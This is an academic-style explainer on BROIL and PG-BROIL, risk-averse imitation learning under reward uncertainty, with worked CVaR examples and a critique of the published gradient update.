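A small mismatch with the estimated feature counts lowers the bound only slightly. Suppose some policy comes within ε of the estimated count for every feature, and the absolute values of each hypothesis's weights sum to at most one. That policy's baseline regret is then at least −ε under every hypothesis, so the optimal objective value is also at least −ε. Brown and colleagues criticize an earlier max-min method for assuming very accurate feature counts, which require an extremely large number of demonstrations. Their own baseline-regret version uses the same kind of estimate, so the criticism also applies to its lower bound of zero.

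### Which features the policy copies

Baseline regret is the sum over features j of w[j] × (μ_policy[j] − μ_demonstrator[j]). If the policy and the demonstrator encounter feature j equally often, its term is zero, however uncertain the weight w[j] is. Javed and colleagues conclude that a policy can hedge by imitating the demonstrator on features of uncertain value and still outperform it on features whose value is well established.

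It is possible to say exactly when a departure pays in the simple case where the policy can change one feature count and leave the rest alone. Let m be the posterior mean of that feature's weight, L the average of its lowest 1 − α of probability and H the average of its highest 1 − α. Encountering the feature more often than the demonstrator raises the objective if λm + (1 − λ)L is positive. Encountering it less often raises the objective if λm + (1 − λ)H is negative. If neither holds, the best choice is the demonstrator's own count. Some invented weights for a delivery robot:

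| Feature | L | m | H | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | More than the demonstrator at every λ |
| Mud | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Less than the demonstrator at every λ |
| Gravel | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | The demonstrator's count up to λ ≈ 0.89, then more |

At λ = 0, the policy copies the demonstrator on every feature whose L and H have opposite signs. As λ rises, it copies a narrower range of features, and at λ = 1 its choice on each feature depends only on the sign of the mean weight.

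Features are often linked in real tasks. For example, delivering more parcels may mean driving through more mud. The weights can also be correlated in the posterior, which can justify departing from the demonstrator in a combination of features even when it justifies no departure in any single feature. Suppose two features have weights 3 and −1 under one hypothesis and −1 and 3 under another, equally probable, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0. One extra unit of either feature alone risks a loss of 1, so neither change is worth making. One extra unit of both gains 2 under each hypothesis.

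How often a posterior supports departing from the demonstrator depends on how it was inferred. Bayesian IRL treats demonstrated actions as mostly good, so it seldom produces near-certainty that the demonstrator was wrong. Javed and colleagues mainly have in mind poor demonstrations that a person has ranked, where the ranking shows which features the better attempts had more of.

Without a posterior, there would be no reason to depart from copying the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues' version of linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), the earlier max-min method, allows any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. The worst-case baseline regret is then minus the largest mismatch in any feature count, as in Brown and Niekum's worst-case bound. It reaches its maximum, zero, only when the policy matches every feature count. The original LPAL could beat the demonstrator because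 it assumed that users knew which features were good.

### A shortcut that the policy takes all at once

Suppose a robot could leave the demonstrated route for a shortcut. The shortcut's return relative to the demonstrated route is +2 with posterior probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its mean baseline regret is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8.

The threshold for λ follows as it did for the robot at the edge of unfamiliar ground. At α = 0.9 the CVaR is −10, and the shortcut beats copying if 0.8λ − 10(1 − λ) is above zero, which requires λ above about 0.926. At α = 0.8 the CVaR is (−10 + 2)/2 = −4, and the threshold falls to about 0.833. Other tail levels give:

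| α | CVaR of the shortcut | Robot takes the shortcut if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | λ > 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | λ > 0.333 |
| 0.6 | −1 | λ > 0.556 |
| 0.8 | −4 | λ > 0.833 |
| 0.9 | −10 | λ > 0.926 |
| 0.99 | −10 | λ > 0.926 |

Taking the shortcut only some of the time has no advantage for the robot here. If it takes the shortcut with probability q, its baseline regret under each hypothesis and its objective are both q times their values for always taking the shortcut. The best choice is therefore q = 1 when the shortcut's objective is positive and q = 0 when it is negative. The best q stays the same from λ = 0 to λ = 0.92 and has switched to the other extreme by λ = 0.93.

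At α = 0.4 and λ = 0, the shortcut and the demonstrated route tie at zero, so a solver may return either, even though the shortcut has the better mean. Setting λ slightly above zero breaks such ties in favour of the option with the better mean.

Both λ and α affect this decision only through the weight that the pessimistic opponent of the previous section gives to the bad hypothesis. The shortcut is worth taking if that weight is below 1/6, the point at which the expected gain, 2 × 5/6, equals the expected loss, 10 × 1/6. The pairs λ = 0.926 with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.833 with α = 0.8 both give a weight of 1/6. The settings are therefore largely interchangeable with only two hypotheses, but with many, α determines how much of the posterior gets extra weight and λ limits how much extra weight it gets.

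λ is not a probability, so λ = 0.9 does not mean "90% safe", and 1 − λ is not an acceptable probability of harm. The shortcut is harmful with probability 0.1 at every setting of λ. With that probability unchanged, the threshold at α = 0.9 would be 0.667 if the harm were −3 instead of −10, and 0.994 if it were −17. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

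### When the best policy is random

In other problems a compromise is best. Suppose action A has a return of 4 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, and action B has returns of 0 and 3. The hypotheses are equally probable and α = 0.5, so a policy's CVaR is the lower of its two returns.

If the policy takes A with probability q, it returns 4q under hypothesis 1 and 3(1 − q) under hypothesis 2, with a mean of 1.5 + 0.5q. The lower of the two returns rises with q until they are equal at q = 3/7, then falls. Up to that point, raising q improves both the mean and the CVaR. Beyond it, each unit of q adds 0.5 to the mean but lowers the CVaR by 3, so raising q further helps only if 0.5λ > 3(1 − λ), or λ > 6/7 (about 0.857).

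The best policy therefore takes A with probability 3/7 for any λ below 6/7, and returns 12/7, about 1.71, under both hypotheses. Above 6/7 it always takes A, with a mean return of 2 and a CVaR of 0. At exactly 6/7, every q from 3/7 to 1 is equally good. Raising λ from 0 to 0.85 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.86 increases the mean return by 0.29 and lowers the CVaR from 1.71 to 0.

Such jumps are typical of finite posteriors. The linear program has finitely many corner solutions, and each remains optimal over a range of λ before another replaces it. More hypotheses usually add corners and make the steps smaller, but not always, since the shortcut's switch would stay all-or-nothing with any number of hypotheses.

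The same payoffs also show how the two performance measures differ at low λ. Suppose the person always took B in the demonstration, and the two hypotheses are still equally probable given that demonstration. Taking A with probability q then has a baseline regret of 4q under hypothesis 1 and −3q under hypothesis 2. The mean is 0.5q and the CVaR is −3q, so the policy copies B exactly until λ reaches 6/7.

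| | λ below 6/7 | λ above 6/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A with probability 3/7 | Always A |
| Baseline regret, demonstrator took B | Always B | Always A |
| Baseline regret, demonstrator took A | Always A | Always A |

Copying B looks reckless when judged by return, because its CVaR is 0. The 3/7 mixture has a CVaR of −9/7 when judged by baseline regret, because it gives up part of the 3 units that the demonstrator would have received under hypothesis 2. Which policy is more cautious depends on whether the user trusts the demonstrator as a standard.

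### What randomizing protects

The 3/7 mixture guarantees an expected return of 12/7, but not a return of 12/7 in any one episode. If the agent acts once, it gets 4, 3 or 0. The probability of getting 0 is 0.5(1 − q) + 0.5q, which is one half for every q, so a single run of the mixture is as likely to return 0 as a single run of A or B.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, study when a random choice can reduce risk. They prove that randomizing cannot improve CVaR, or any weighted average of CVaRs at different tail levels, if the random choice counts as part of the uncertain outcome. BROIL's weighted sum is such an average, because the mean is the CVaR at α = 0. In the A-and-B example, applying the same objective to the outcomes of single episodes would give a CVaR of 0 for every q, so a user would choose A at any λ above zero.

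Randomizing helps in BROIL because ψ is an expected return, which averages over the agent's random choice between A and B before CVaR is computed. In effect, BROIL credits the agent with 3/7 of A's payoff plus 4/7 of B's. Delage and colleagues show that, for CVaR and other convex risk measures, receiving such a blend is never riskier than receiving one of the two payoffs at random with the same weights. BROIL's CVaR is therefore an optimistic estimate of the tail of a single episode's return.

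A game with an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions illustrates the benefit of randomizing. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing a dollar if the ball is that colour and winning a dollar otherwise. Whichever colour the player names, the worst possible urn contains only balls of that colour, so the loss is certain. A player who picks the colour by a fair coin flip has an expected gain of zero with any urn, though each draw still wins or loses a dollar.

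The hedge works for someone who cares about average return. A thousand robots following the 3/7 policy, or one robot repeating the task a thousand times, would average close to 12/7 per episode under either hypothesis. A policy that randomizes again at each of many steps gets some of this averaging within one episode. But if a single wrong choice can wreck the robot or injure someone, the average is little reassurance. Ruling out random policies would remove the discrepancy, but the problem would then be NP-hard, as already described.

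### Choosing λ and α

Brown and colleagues let users choose λ according to their tolerance for risk. In their examples, a car that meets a strange object calls for a low λ and a vacuum cleaner calls for a high one, but they give no rule for setting it. Brown's (2020) dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which includes the method, describes λ as how much one values expected return over reducing risk. More demonstrations cannot reveal that preference if the demonstrator was never asked about it.

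Published values of λ are little help in choosing one for a new task. Javed and colleagues report results at the λ that performed best on each task, which was 0.8 for a simulated litter-collecting robot and 0.3 for an Atari boxing game. Choosing λ this way requires a score for the true task, which an imitation learner does not have. The gap between the two values does show that no default suits every task.

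It is easier to choose λ by starting from an exchange rate. A user who would accept a fall of up to r units in the tail average for one more unit in the overall average should set λ = r/(1 + r). Accepting 4 units gives λ = 0.8. At α = 0.9, the shortcut lowers the tail average by 10 units and raises the overall average by 0.8, a rate of 12.5, which again gives the threshold of 0.926. This method works only if the hypotheses share a meaningful scale of reward.

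Few people can state such a rate in the abstract, so it makes sense to solve the program for a range of λ values and compare how the distinct policies behave. The user can then choose between them based on their behaviour, mean and CVaR. Because the solution jumps between policies as λ changes, evenly spaced values may produce only two or three policies, or miss one that is optimal over a narrow range.

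Another option is to set a floor for the CVaR and maximize the mean subject to it. This adds one constraint, and the problem is still a linear program. In the A-and-B example, a floor of 1 gives q = 2/3 and a mean of 1.83. No value of λ makes that policy the only optimum, since it is optimal only at λ = 6/7, where it ties with other policies.

The right α depends on the probability of the least likely bad hypothesis that the user wants to plan for. If the harmful reward has a probability of 0.1, a tail of 0.5 averages it with harmless ones, and in the shortcut example raising α beyond 0.9 has no further effect. Javed and colleagues found in their experiments that λ had little or no effect on behaviour for α up to 0.8. This isn't a general rule, since the decision in the shortcut example still depends on λ at α = 0.8. But it is a sensible warning, because the average over a wide tail of mostly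 ordinary hypotheses is close to the overall mean.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Brown and colleagues liked the adjustable caution but was not convinced that CVaR was the best way to adjust it, and thought the key issue was how to handle a misspecified prior. Adjusting λ or α does not address that issue, because both only change the weights of hypotheses already in the posterior. A reward function that was left out has no influence on the policy, whatever the values of λ and α.

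## The policy-gradient version for continuous tasks

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, so it can't handle tasks where positions and velocities vary continuously and the robot learns by trial and error. Dividing the continuous values into cells soon produces too many states, as with the seven-jointed robot arm. Brown and colleagues suggested policy gradient methods for continuous tasks, and Javed and colleagues developed the idea into PG-BROIL the following year.

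### Improving a policy from sampled rollouts

In a policy gradient method, the policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and returns a probability for each action. The network's parameters are written θ. The agent runs its current policy, records a batch of trajectories called rollouts, and adjusts θ in the direction that most increases the estimated return. If vᵢ is the policy's return under reward hypothesis i, the gradient is

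∇vᵢ ≈ average over rollouts of Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · Aᵢ(s_t, a_t)

The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state if hypothesis i is true. A step along this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

The gradient formula contains no transition probabilities. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum of terms for the starting state, the actions and the state transitions. Only the action terms depend on θ, so the others vanish when the sum is differentiated. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled rollouts without a model of the dynamics.

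### The gradient of the BROIL objective

The gradient of the objective's mean term is Σ pᵢ∇vᵢ, where pᵢ is the posterior probability of hypothesis i. The CVaR term is harder to differentiate because changing the policy can change which hypotheses are in the tail.

Javed and colleagues score the same batch of rollouts under all N hypotheses, which gives an estimate of every vᵢ. They then look for σ*, the threshold that maximizes Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression

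σ − Σᵢ pᵢ(σ − vᵢ)₊ / (1 − α)

This expression is piecewise linear in σ, with breakpoints at v₁, …, v_N. Its maximum is therefore at one of those points, so the algorithm only has to check N values.

With σ* held fixed, only hypotheses at or below it contribute to the gradient:

∇CVaR ≈ Σ pᵢ∇vᵢ / (1 − α), summed over hypotheses with vᵢ ≤ σ*

Javed and colleagues call this an approximate subgradient. A subgradient stands in for the gradient where a function has a kink, and CVaR can have one wherever two hypotheses change places at the edge of the tail. Combining the two parts and collecting the terms for each action gives a single weight that takes the place of the advantage:

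w_t = Σᵢ pᵢ · cᵢ · Aᵢ(s_t, a_t)

The factor cᵢ is λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) for hypotheses in the tail and λ for the rest.

Advantages are linear in the reward, so w_t is the advantage under a single blended reward function, Σ pᵢcᵢrᵢ. This makes PG-BROIL an ordinary policy gradient method whose reward function changes whenever a different set of hypotheses forms the tail.

### One update by hand

Suppose four equally probable hypotheses give the current policy returns of 10, 6, 2 and −8, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. The tail is the worst half, so the CVaR is (2 − 8)/2 = −3. Checking the four candidates for σ gives:

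| σ | Expected shortfall below σ | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | −3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | −5 |

The values 2 and 6 tie. With σ* = 2, the tail factor is 0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.5 and the factor for the other hypotheses is 0.5. Multiplying these factors by the probability of 0.25 gives the weights in the next table. The last column lists invented advantages for one action.

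| Return under the hypothesis | Weight in the update | Advantage of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.375 | −1 |
| −8 | 0.375 | −3 |

The average advantage over the posterior is 0.5, so a risk-neutral update would make this action more likely. PG-BROIL's weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.375 − 1.125 = −0.75, so its update makes the action less likely. Applying the same weights to the four returns gives −0.25, which matches the BROIL objective, halfway between the mean of 2.5 and the CVaR of −3.

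### The algorithm and its PPO variant

The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of rollouts.
2. Estimate the policy's return under each of the N hypotheses.
3. Find σ* by checking the N estimates.
4. Compute w_t for every action in the batch.
5. Move θ along the average of ∇log π(a_t | s_t) · w_t.

Scoring each rollout N times takes more computation but no extra experience, and collecting experience is often the bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Methods that apply CVaR to chance events under a known reward learn mainly from the worst rollouts. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, argue that these methods use samples inefficiently because they neglect the other rollouts, and *Return Capping* (2025) proposes another remedy. PG-BROIL avoids this problem because its tail consists of hypotheses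 instead of rollouts, so every rollout contributes to every update.

Estimating the advantages takes more computation, since it usually requires a learned prediction of future reward for each hypothesis. If rewards are linear in a few features, the agent can instead learn to predict future feature totals and multiply them by each hypothesis's weights.

In the baseline-regret version, the algorithm subtracts the demonstrator's estimated return from each vᵢ before finding the tail. The demonstrator's return does not depend on θ, so the subtraction affects only which hypotheses fall in the tail. Suppose the demonstrator's returns in the example above are 8, 9, 1 and −8. The policy's baseline regrets are then 2, −3, 1 and 0, and the tail is the second and fourth hypotheses instead of the third and fourth. Javed and colleagues suggest that this version may also reduce the variance of the gradient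 estimate. Since the advantages are the same in both versions, any such reduction would have to come from a steadier choice of tail.

A plain gradient step can change a policy too much at once. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, takes several small steps on each batch and removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected it. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The PPO version of PG-BROIL maximizes the average of

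- min(ρw, (1 + ε)w) when w is positive or zero
- min(ρw, (1 − ε)w) when w is negative

Javed and colleagues set ε = 0.2. Raising the probability of an action with a positive weight above 1.2 times its old value then doesn't improve the objective any further, and neither does lowering the probability of an action with a negative weight below 0.8 times its old value. The algorithm chooses σ* once per batch, so the tail stays fixed through all the small steps, even if the policy changes enough that it would do worst under a different hypothesis. They used this version for most of their tasks, with 4,000 environment steps per batch by default. For the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, they used REINFORCE, an older algorithm without clipping.

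### Too much weight at the edge of the tail

The published update is correct when returns under the posterior have a continuous distribution, but it can give the tail too much weight when the posterior covers only a few reward hypotheses.

For the same four hypotheses with α = 0.9, the tail covers 10% of the posterior. The worst hypothesis alone has a probability of 25%, so the CVaR is the return under that hypothesis, −8. If that return rises by 0.1, so does the CVaR. The worst hypothesis should therefore have a weight of 1 in the CVaR gradient, but the published formula gives it 0.25/0.1 = 2.5.

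The error comes from holding σ* fixed. At σ* = −8, the shortfall of the worst hypothesis is at its kink. If the return under that hypothesis falls to −8.1, the expression with σ fixed at −8 falls by 0.25, a slope of 2.5. If the return rises to −7.9, the expression doesn't change. The true slope is 1 in both directions because the best σ moves with the return.

The correct weights are those of the pessimistic opponent described with the linear program, who fills each hypothesis's cap from the worst upwards:

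- qᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − α) for hypotheses below σ*
- qᵢ = 1 − P(v < σ*)/(1 − α) for the hypothesis at σ*
- qᵢ = 0 for hypotheses above σ*

If several hypotheses tie at σ*, they can share the remaining weight in proportion to their probabilities. The corrected action weight is Σᵢ [λpᵢ + (1 − λ)qᵢ] · Aᵢ. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) gives the same closed form for outcomes on either side of σ*. It does not specify the weight at σ*, but the weights must total 1, which determines it.

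The correction also resolves the tie in the earlier example. If a program picks σ* = 6 instead of 2, the published formula puts three hypotheses in the tail, and the weights add up to 1.25. The corrected formula gives the hypothesis at 6 a weight of 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0 in the CVaR part, so the update is the same for either choice of σ*.

The earlier paper *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) derives a similar formula that does not have this problem. It gives the CVaR gradient for risk over trajectories, where the policy changes the probability of each outcome. Each term is multiplied by the outcome's distance from the edge of the tail, so an outcome exactly at the edge contributes nothing. In PG-BROIL, the probabilities of the hypotheses are fixed and the policy changes the returns, so the edge term remains.

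With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the correction changes the four weights as follows:

| Return under the hypothesis | Published weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| −8 | 1.375 | 0.625 |

If an action has an advantage of 3 under each of the first three hypotheses and −1 under the worst, its corrected weight is 1.125 − 0.625 = 0.5, so the update should make the action more likely. The published formula gives 1.125 − 1.375 = −0.25 and makes it less likely.

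The published update is in effect the exact update for a more cautious λ. Let k be the total weight that the formula puts on the tail before multiplying by 1 − λ, which is P(v ≤ σ*)/(1 − α). The update then points in the direction that is correct for

λ′ = λ / (λ + (1 − λ)k)

In this example k is 2.5, so a user who sets λ = 0.5 gets the behaviour of λ′ = 0.286. The step size also changes by a factor of λ + (1 − λ)k. If the tail contains several hypotheses, the update also behaves as if the tail were slightly wider, because it counts the hypothesis at the edge in full.

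Two of Javed and colleagues' tasks have this problem if their code follows the published formula. The cart-and-pole task has seven equally probable hypotheses and α = 0.95, so k = (1/7)/0.05 ≈ 2.86. In the navigation task, α = 0.96 and the worst hypothesis has a probability of 0.05, so k = 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 whenever that hypothesis is the only one in the tail.

| λ set by the user | Effective λ, cart and pole | Effective λ, navigation |
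|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The effective λ still equals λ at 0 and 1, and it still rises as λ rises. Sweeping λ therefore still produces policies ranging from cautious to risk-neutral, and the general finding that lower values give more cautious behaviour still holds. However, the λ values attached to particular policies are unreliable, and a user who chose λ to match an acceptable trade-off between mean and CVaR would get a more cautious policy than intended.

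The error shrinks with more hypotheses. With N equally probable hypotheses and no ties, k exceeds 1 by less than 1/(N(1 − α)), which is 1% for 2,000 hypotheses at α = 0.95. Javed and colleagues kept 20 posterior samples for their imitation experiments, so a 5% tail contains exactly one sample. Two values of σ then tie, and k = 1 if the program picks the lower value and k = 2 if it picks the higher. Rounding error may determine which one it picks.

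### Instability near λ = 0

Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable when λ was close to zero. In the navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. An exact solution at λ = 0 has the highest CVaR of any policy, so the lower CVaR reflects a failure of the optimization and is not evidence against the objective. Javed and colleagues blamed an excessive focus on tail risk and thought the likely cause was the indicator function, which switches a hypothesis fully in or out of the tail.

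Such a switch can keep gradient ascent from converging, as in the earlier problem with actions A and B. The CVaR there is highest when the agent takes A with probability q = 3/7 (about 0.43). It rises by 4 per unit of q below that point and falls by 3 per unit above it, so the slope doesn't shrink near the best policy. With a step size of 0.02 and λ = 0, gradient ascent on q starting from 0.42 goes to 0.50, 0.44, 0.38, 0.46, 0.40, 0.48 and back to 0.42, then repeats this cycle. Smaller steps make the cycle narrower. A higher λ also helps, because the change in slope at the best q is 7(1 − λ), which is 7 at λ = 0 and 1.4 at λ = 0.8.

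Noise makes this worse, since the agent can only estimate returns from rollouts. If two hypotheses have nearly equal returns, chance differences between batches decide which one is in the tail. The noise also makes the estimated CVaR too low on average, because whichever hypothesis happens to look worst gets the extra weight. Using a small sample of hypotheses to represent a larger posterior has the opposite effect, making the policy look safer than it is. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a CVaR estimated from posterior samples is biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows. With only one sampled hypothesis, the estimated CVaR is the return under that hypothesis, which on average equals the posterior mean.

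The overweighted edge may add to the instability. In the navigation task, the hypotheses differ only in the cost of one region. If no rollout in a batch enters that region, all the returns are identical, and the published formula puts every hypothesis in the tail. With α = 0.96 (so k = 25) and λ = 0.2, the weights in such a batch add up to 20.2, compared with 1.2 when only the worst hypothesis is in the tail. This jump in scale would matter less at λ = 0.8, where the totals are 5.8 and 1.05. PPO's clipping limits the damage, as does any rescaling of the weights before the update.

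Users who want a very cautious policy should train at several small values of λ, estimate each policy's mean and CVaR, and discard any policy that another beats on both.

### A smooth alternative to CVaR

If the switch were the main problem, a risk measure without one should train more reliably. Javed and colleagues tried the entropic risk measure, which replaces CVaR with

−(1/η) · log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−ηvᵢ)

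The parameter η is positive, and higher values mean more caution. (Javed and colleagues call it α, but it has nothing to do with the tail level.) This measure is differentiable everywhere. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the ∇vᵢ, with softmax weights

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−ηvᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−ηvⱼ)

These weights replace the CVaR weights in the update, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The new weights always sum to 1, so this version avoids the problem at the edge of the tail. For the four returns 10, 6, 2 and −8, η = 0.1 gives weights of 0.09, 0.14, 0.21 and 0.56. As η approaches 0, the weights approach the posterior probabilities, and as η grows, they concentrate on the worst hypothesis.

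The results were similar to those with CVaR. On the cart-and-pole task, Javed and colleagues found a similar trade-off between mean and risk, and similar stability. In the navigation task, the robot cut across the edge of the uncertain region at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, whereas with CVaR it avoided the region entirely. The litter-collecting robot did best at λ = 0.7, compared with 0.8 with CVaR.

The similar stability is only weak evidence against blaming the indicator function, because the clearest failure with CVaR was in the navigation task, not the cart-and-pole task. Softmax weights can also change almost as abruptly as an indicator. At η = 1, the worst of the four hypotheses gets a weight of 0.99995, and if another hypothesis became worse than it by a few units, nearly all of that weight would shift to the other hypothesis.

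The entropic measure has its own practical drawbacks. Doubling every reward leaves the CVaR weights unchanged but has the same effect on the softmax weights as doubling η. In the example with η = 0.1, it raises the weight on the worst hypothesis from 0.56 to 0.82. This is awkward in inverse reinforcement learning, where the scale of the reward is largely a matter of convention. Javed and colleagues used η = 0.001 in one task and η = 1 in another. The softmax weights also have no cap. With η = 1, a hypothesis of probability 0.001 gets about 96% of the weight if its return is 10 units below the return under all the others. CVaR at α = 0.95 would give it at most 2%.

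### What convergence theory offers

Javed and colleagues support PG-BROIL with experiments but do not prove that it converges. Tamar and colleagues saw no reason to expect an efficient exact solution for general risk objectives over trajectories, so they aimed for a locally optimal policy. Later theoretical work gives a convergence rate for a problem closer to PG-BROIL's, in which the risk is over a posterior.

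Wang, Lin and Zhou, in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, consider an agent that is uncertain about the transition probabilities. It minimizes a coherent risk measure, a class that includes CVaR, of its loss over the posterior. After T gradient steps, each using r posterior samples, they prove that the expected size of the gradient is of order

T^(−1/2) + r^(−1/2)

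To halve the error, the agent therefore needs four times as many steps and four times as many samples per step, or sixteen times as many samples in all. The guarantee covers only stationary points, where the gradient is zero, and such a point may not be the best policy.

The proof uses the uncertain transitions mainly through bounds on the loss and its gradient, so it should also apply to uncertain rewards when the posterior is continuous and the objective is smooth. A fixed list of hypotheses does not meet those conditions. The proof chooses a step size based on how quickly the gradient can change, but at a kink in the objective the gradient changes instantly, so no step size is small enough, as in the endless cycle in the two-action problem. For CVaR, Wang and colleagues also assume that no single hypothesis has positive probability at the edge of the tail, which makes a formula like the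 published PG-BROIL update exact.

Their analysis also omits sampling error from rollouts, which PG-BROIL cannot avoid because it estimates every return and advantage from them. Their algorithm plans with a known model for each sampled hypothesis, so its gradient is noisy only because it draws a limited number of hypotheses. PG-BROIL also keeps the same N hypotheses throughout training, so more gradient steps cannot correct for an unrepresentative set.

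Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transition models in one respect. Wang and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point for a fixed posterior over transition models, because that problem is not convex even in terms of occupancies. The BROIL objective is concave in its single set of occupancies. Wang and colleagues use this kind of hidden convexity to show that, in a single known environment, a stationary point is globally optimal if the policy parameters can represent nearby occupancies well enough. The same reasoning should apply to a smooth BROIL objective when the policy is a small table of action probabilities. It does not extend to a typical neural network, because the occupancies a network can produce need not form a convex set.

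Wang and colleagues also prove that their policy approaches the true optimum as data accumulate, because the posterior concentrates on the true transition model. A similar result for rewards would require demonstrations that eventually identify the reward. The delivery robot's demonstrations never do, because they don't include lava.

The experiments used 50 independent data sets from Frozen Lake, a small benchmark. With five data points per set, the average loss was 32.9 when the agent optimized CVaR at a tail level of 0.9, 33.9 when it planned for the posterior average, and 37.1 when it planned with the single most likely transition model. The best possible loss was 32.5. With 50 data points, the losses were much closer, at 32.74 for CVaR, 32.78 for the posterior average and 33.34 for the most likely model. These results show that a gradient method can optimize CVaR over a posterior well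 enough to help when data are scarce, at least in a small problem with uncertain transitions and a known loss.

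## Small problems solved exactly

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two problems small enough for the linear program to solve exactly. Because the program finds a global optimum, any odd behaviour in the resulting policies comes from the objective, the posterior or the problem itself, rather than from failed training, which is a possible cause with PG-BROIL near λ = 0.

### When to repair an ageing machine

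Machine replacement is a common test problem in research on planning with uncertain models. A factory has many machines whose parts are expensive to replace, but leaving old parts in place may damage the machines at an uncertain cost. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) use a version from Delage and Mannor in which the transition probabilities describing how a machine deteriorates are uncertain. Brown and colleagues instead made the costs uncertain and treated the transition probabilities as known, as the linear program requires.

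Brown and colleagues model a machine with four states for successive stages of ageing. In each state, the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. The discount factor is 0.95, and the machine is equally likely to start in any state. The cost of replacing parts has a normal distribution, while the cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail of high ones. The gamma distribution's mean is low, but its tail grows as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so the agent plans with a prior over rewards and measures performance by return. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and set α = 0.99, so the tail of worst outcomes contains 20 of them.

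At λ = 1 the policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. As λ falls, it starts to replace them some of the time. At λ = 0 it always replaces them in state 4 and does so with some probability in states 2 and 3.

The most cautious policy still leaves some old parts in place because the cost of replacement is uncertain too. If the two costs vary independently, an agent can reduce its tail risk by mixing the two actions, much as an investor does by holding two different shares. Suppose doing nothing costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise costs nothing, while replacement costs 3 or 5 with equal probability. The mean costs are 1 and 4, so a mean-reward planner never replaces parts. With α = 0.8, always replacing and never replacing both have an average cost of 5 in the tail, the worst 20% of outcomes. Doing nothing one time in six lowers this to about 4.58, the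 lowest any mixture can achieve.

A randomized policy is easier to justify here than in most settings because a factory has many machines. The factory can replace the parts in five sixths of them, and its average cost will then be close to the expected cost that BROIL calculates.

Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little mean return greatly improved CVaR, and that the policies with λ below 1 had much shorter tails than the risk-neutral one. This is unsurprising, because the cost distributions give neglect a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one. With thin tails, the policies for different λ would have been much more alike. The study confirms that BROIL finds the trade-off when there is one, but it does not show how often real maintenance problems have cost distributions of this shape.

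### A demonstration that never reaches the red cells

The other problem starts from a demonstration. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a small grid of white and red cells, and an episode ends at the bottom right corner. Each colour has an unknown cost, moves always succeed, and the discount factor is again 0.95. The single demonstration stays on white cells until it reaches the exit. This suggests that red is worse than white and that leaving the grid is good, but it doesn't show how much worse red is. The size of that difference matters in the top right of the grid, where the demonstrator never went and the shortest way out crosses red cells.

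Brown and colleagues inferred the posterior by Bayesian IRL with β = 10 and set α = 0.95. They report 2,000 samples, but the plots in Brown's dissertation show 300 sampled reward functions. The 2,000 is probably the total number of sampler steps, since discarding the first 500 and keeping every fifth one after that leaves exactly 300. The 5% tail would then contain 15 reward functions instead of 100.

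A sample of 300 is probably enough for this problem. There are only two weights, one for each colour, and the sampler scales every pair to length one, so each hypothesis is a point on a circle that a single angle describes. Tasks with dozens of features would need far more samples to cover the posterior equally well.

The baseline-regret version avoids red completely at λ = 0 and increasingly takes shortcuts as λ rises. The dissertation shows four distinct policies, with changes at λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. BROIL switches policy when the CVaR lost per unit of mean gained equals λ/(1 − λ), so the first change from the most cautious policy loses at most 0.11 units of CVaR per unit of mean gained, the second at most 0.43, and the third at most 2.33. From λ = 0.7 upwards, the policy is optimal for the mean reward.

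The return version behaves quite differently. Even at λ = 0, it takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right. Some invented numbers show why a policy that considers only the tail would enter a cell of unknown cost. Suppose an agent in the top right can reach the exit by a detour over six white cells or by a shortcut over one red and two white cells. Two hypotheses are equally probable, α = 0.5, and there is no discounting:

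| | White −0.6, red −0.8 | White −0.1, red −0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the detour | −3.6 | −0.6 |
| Return of the shortcut | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Shortcut minus detour | 1.6 | −0.6 |

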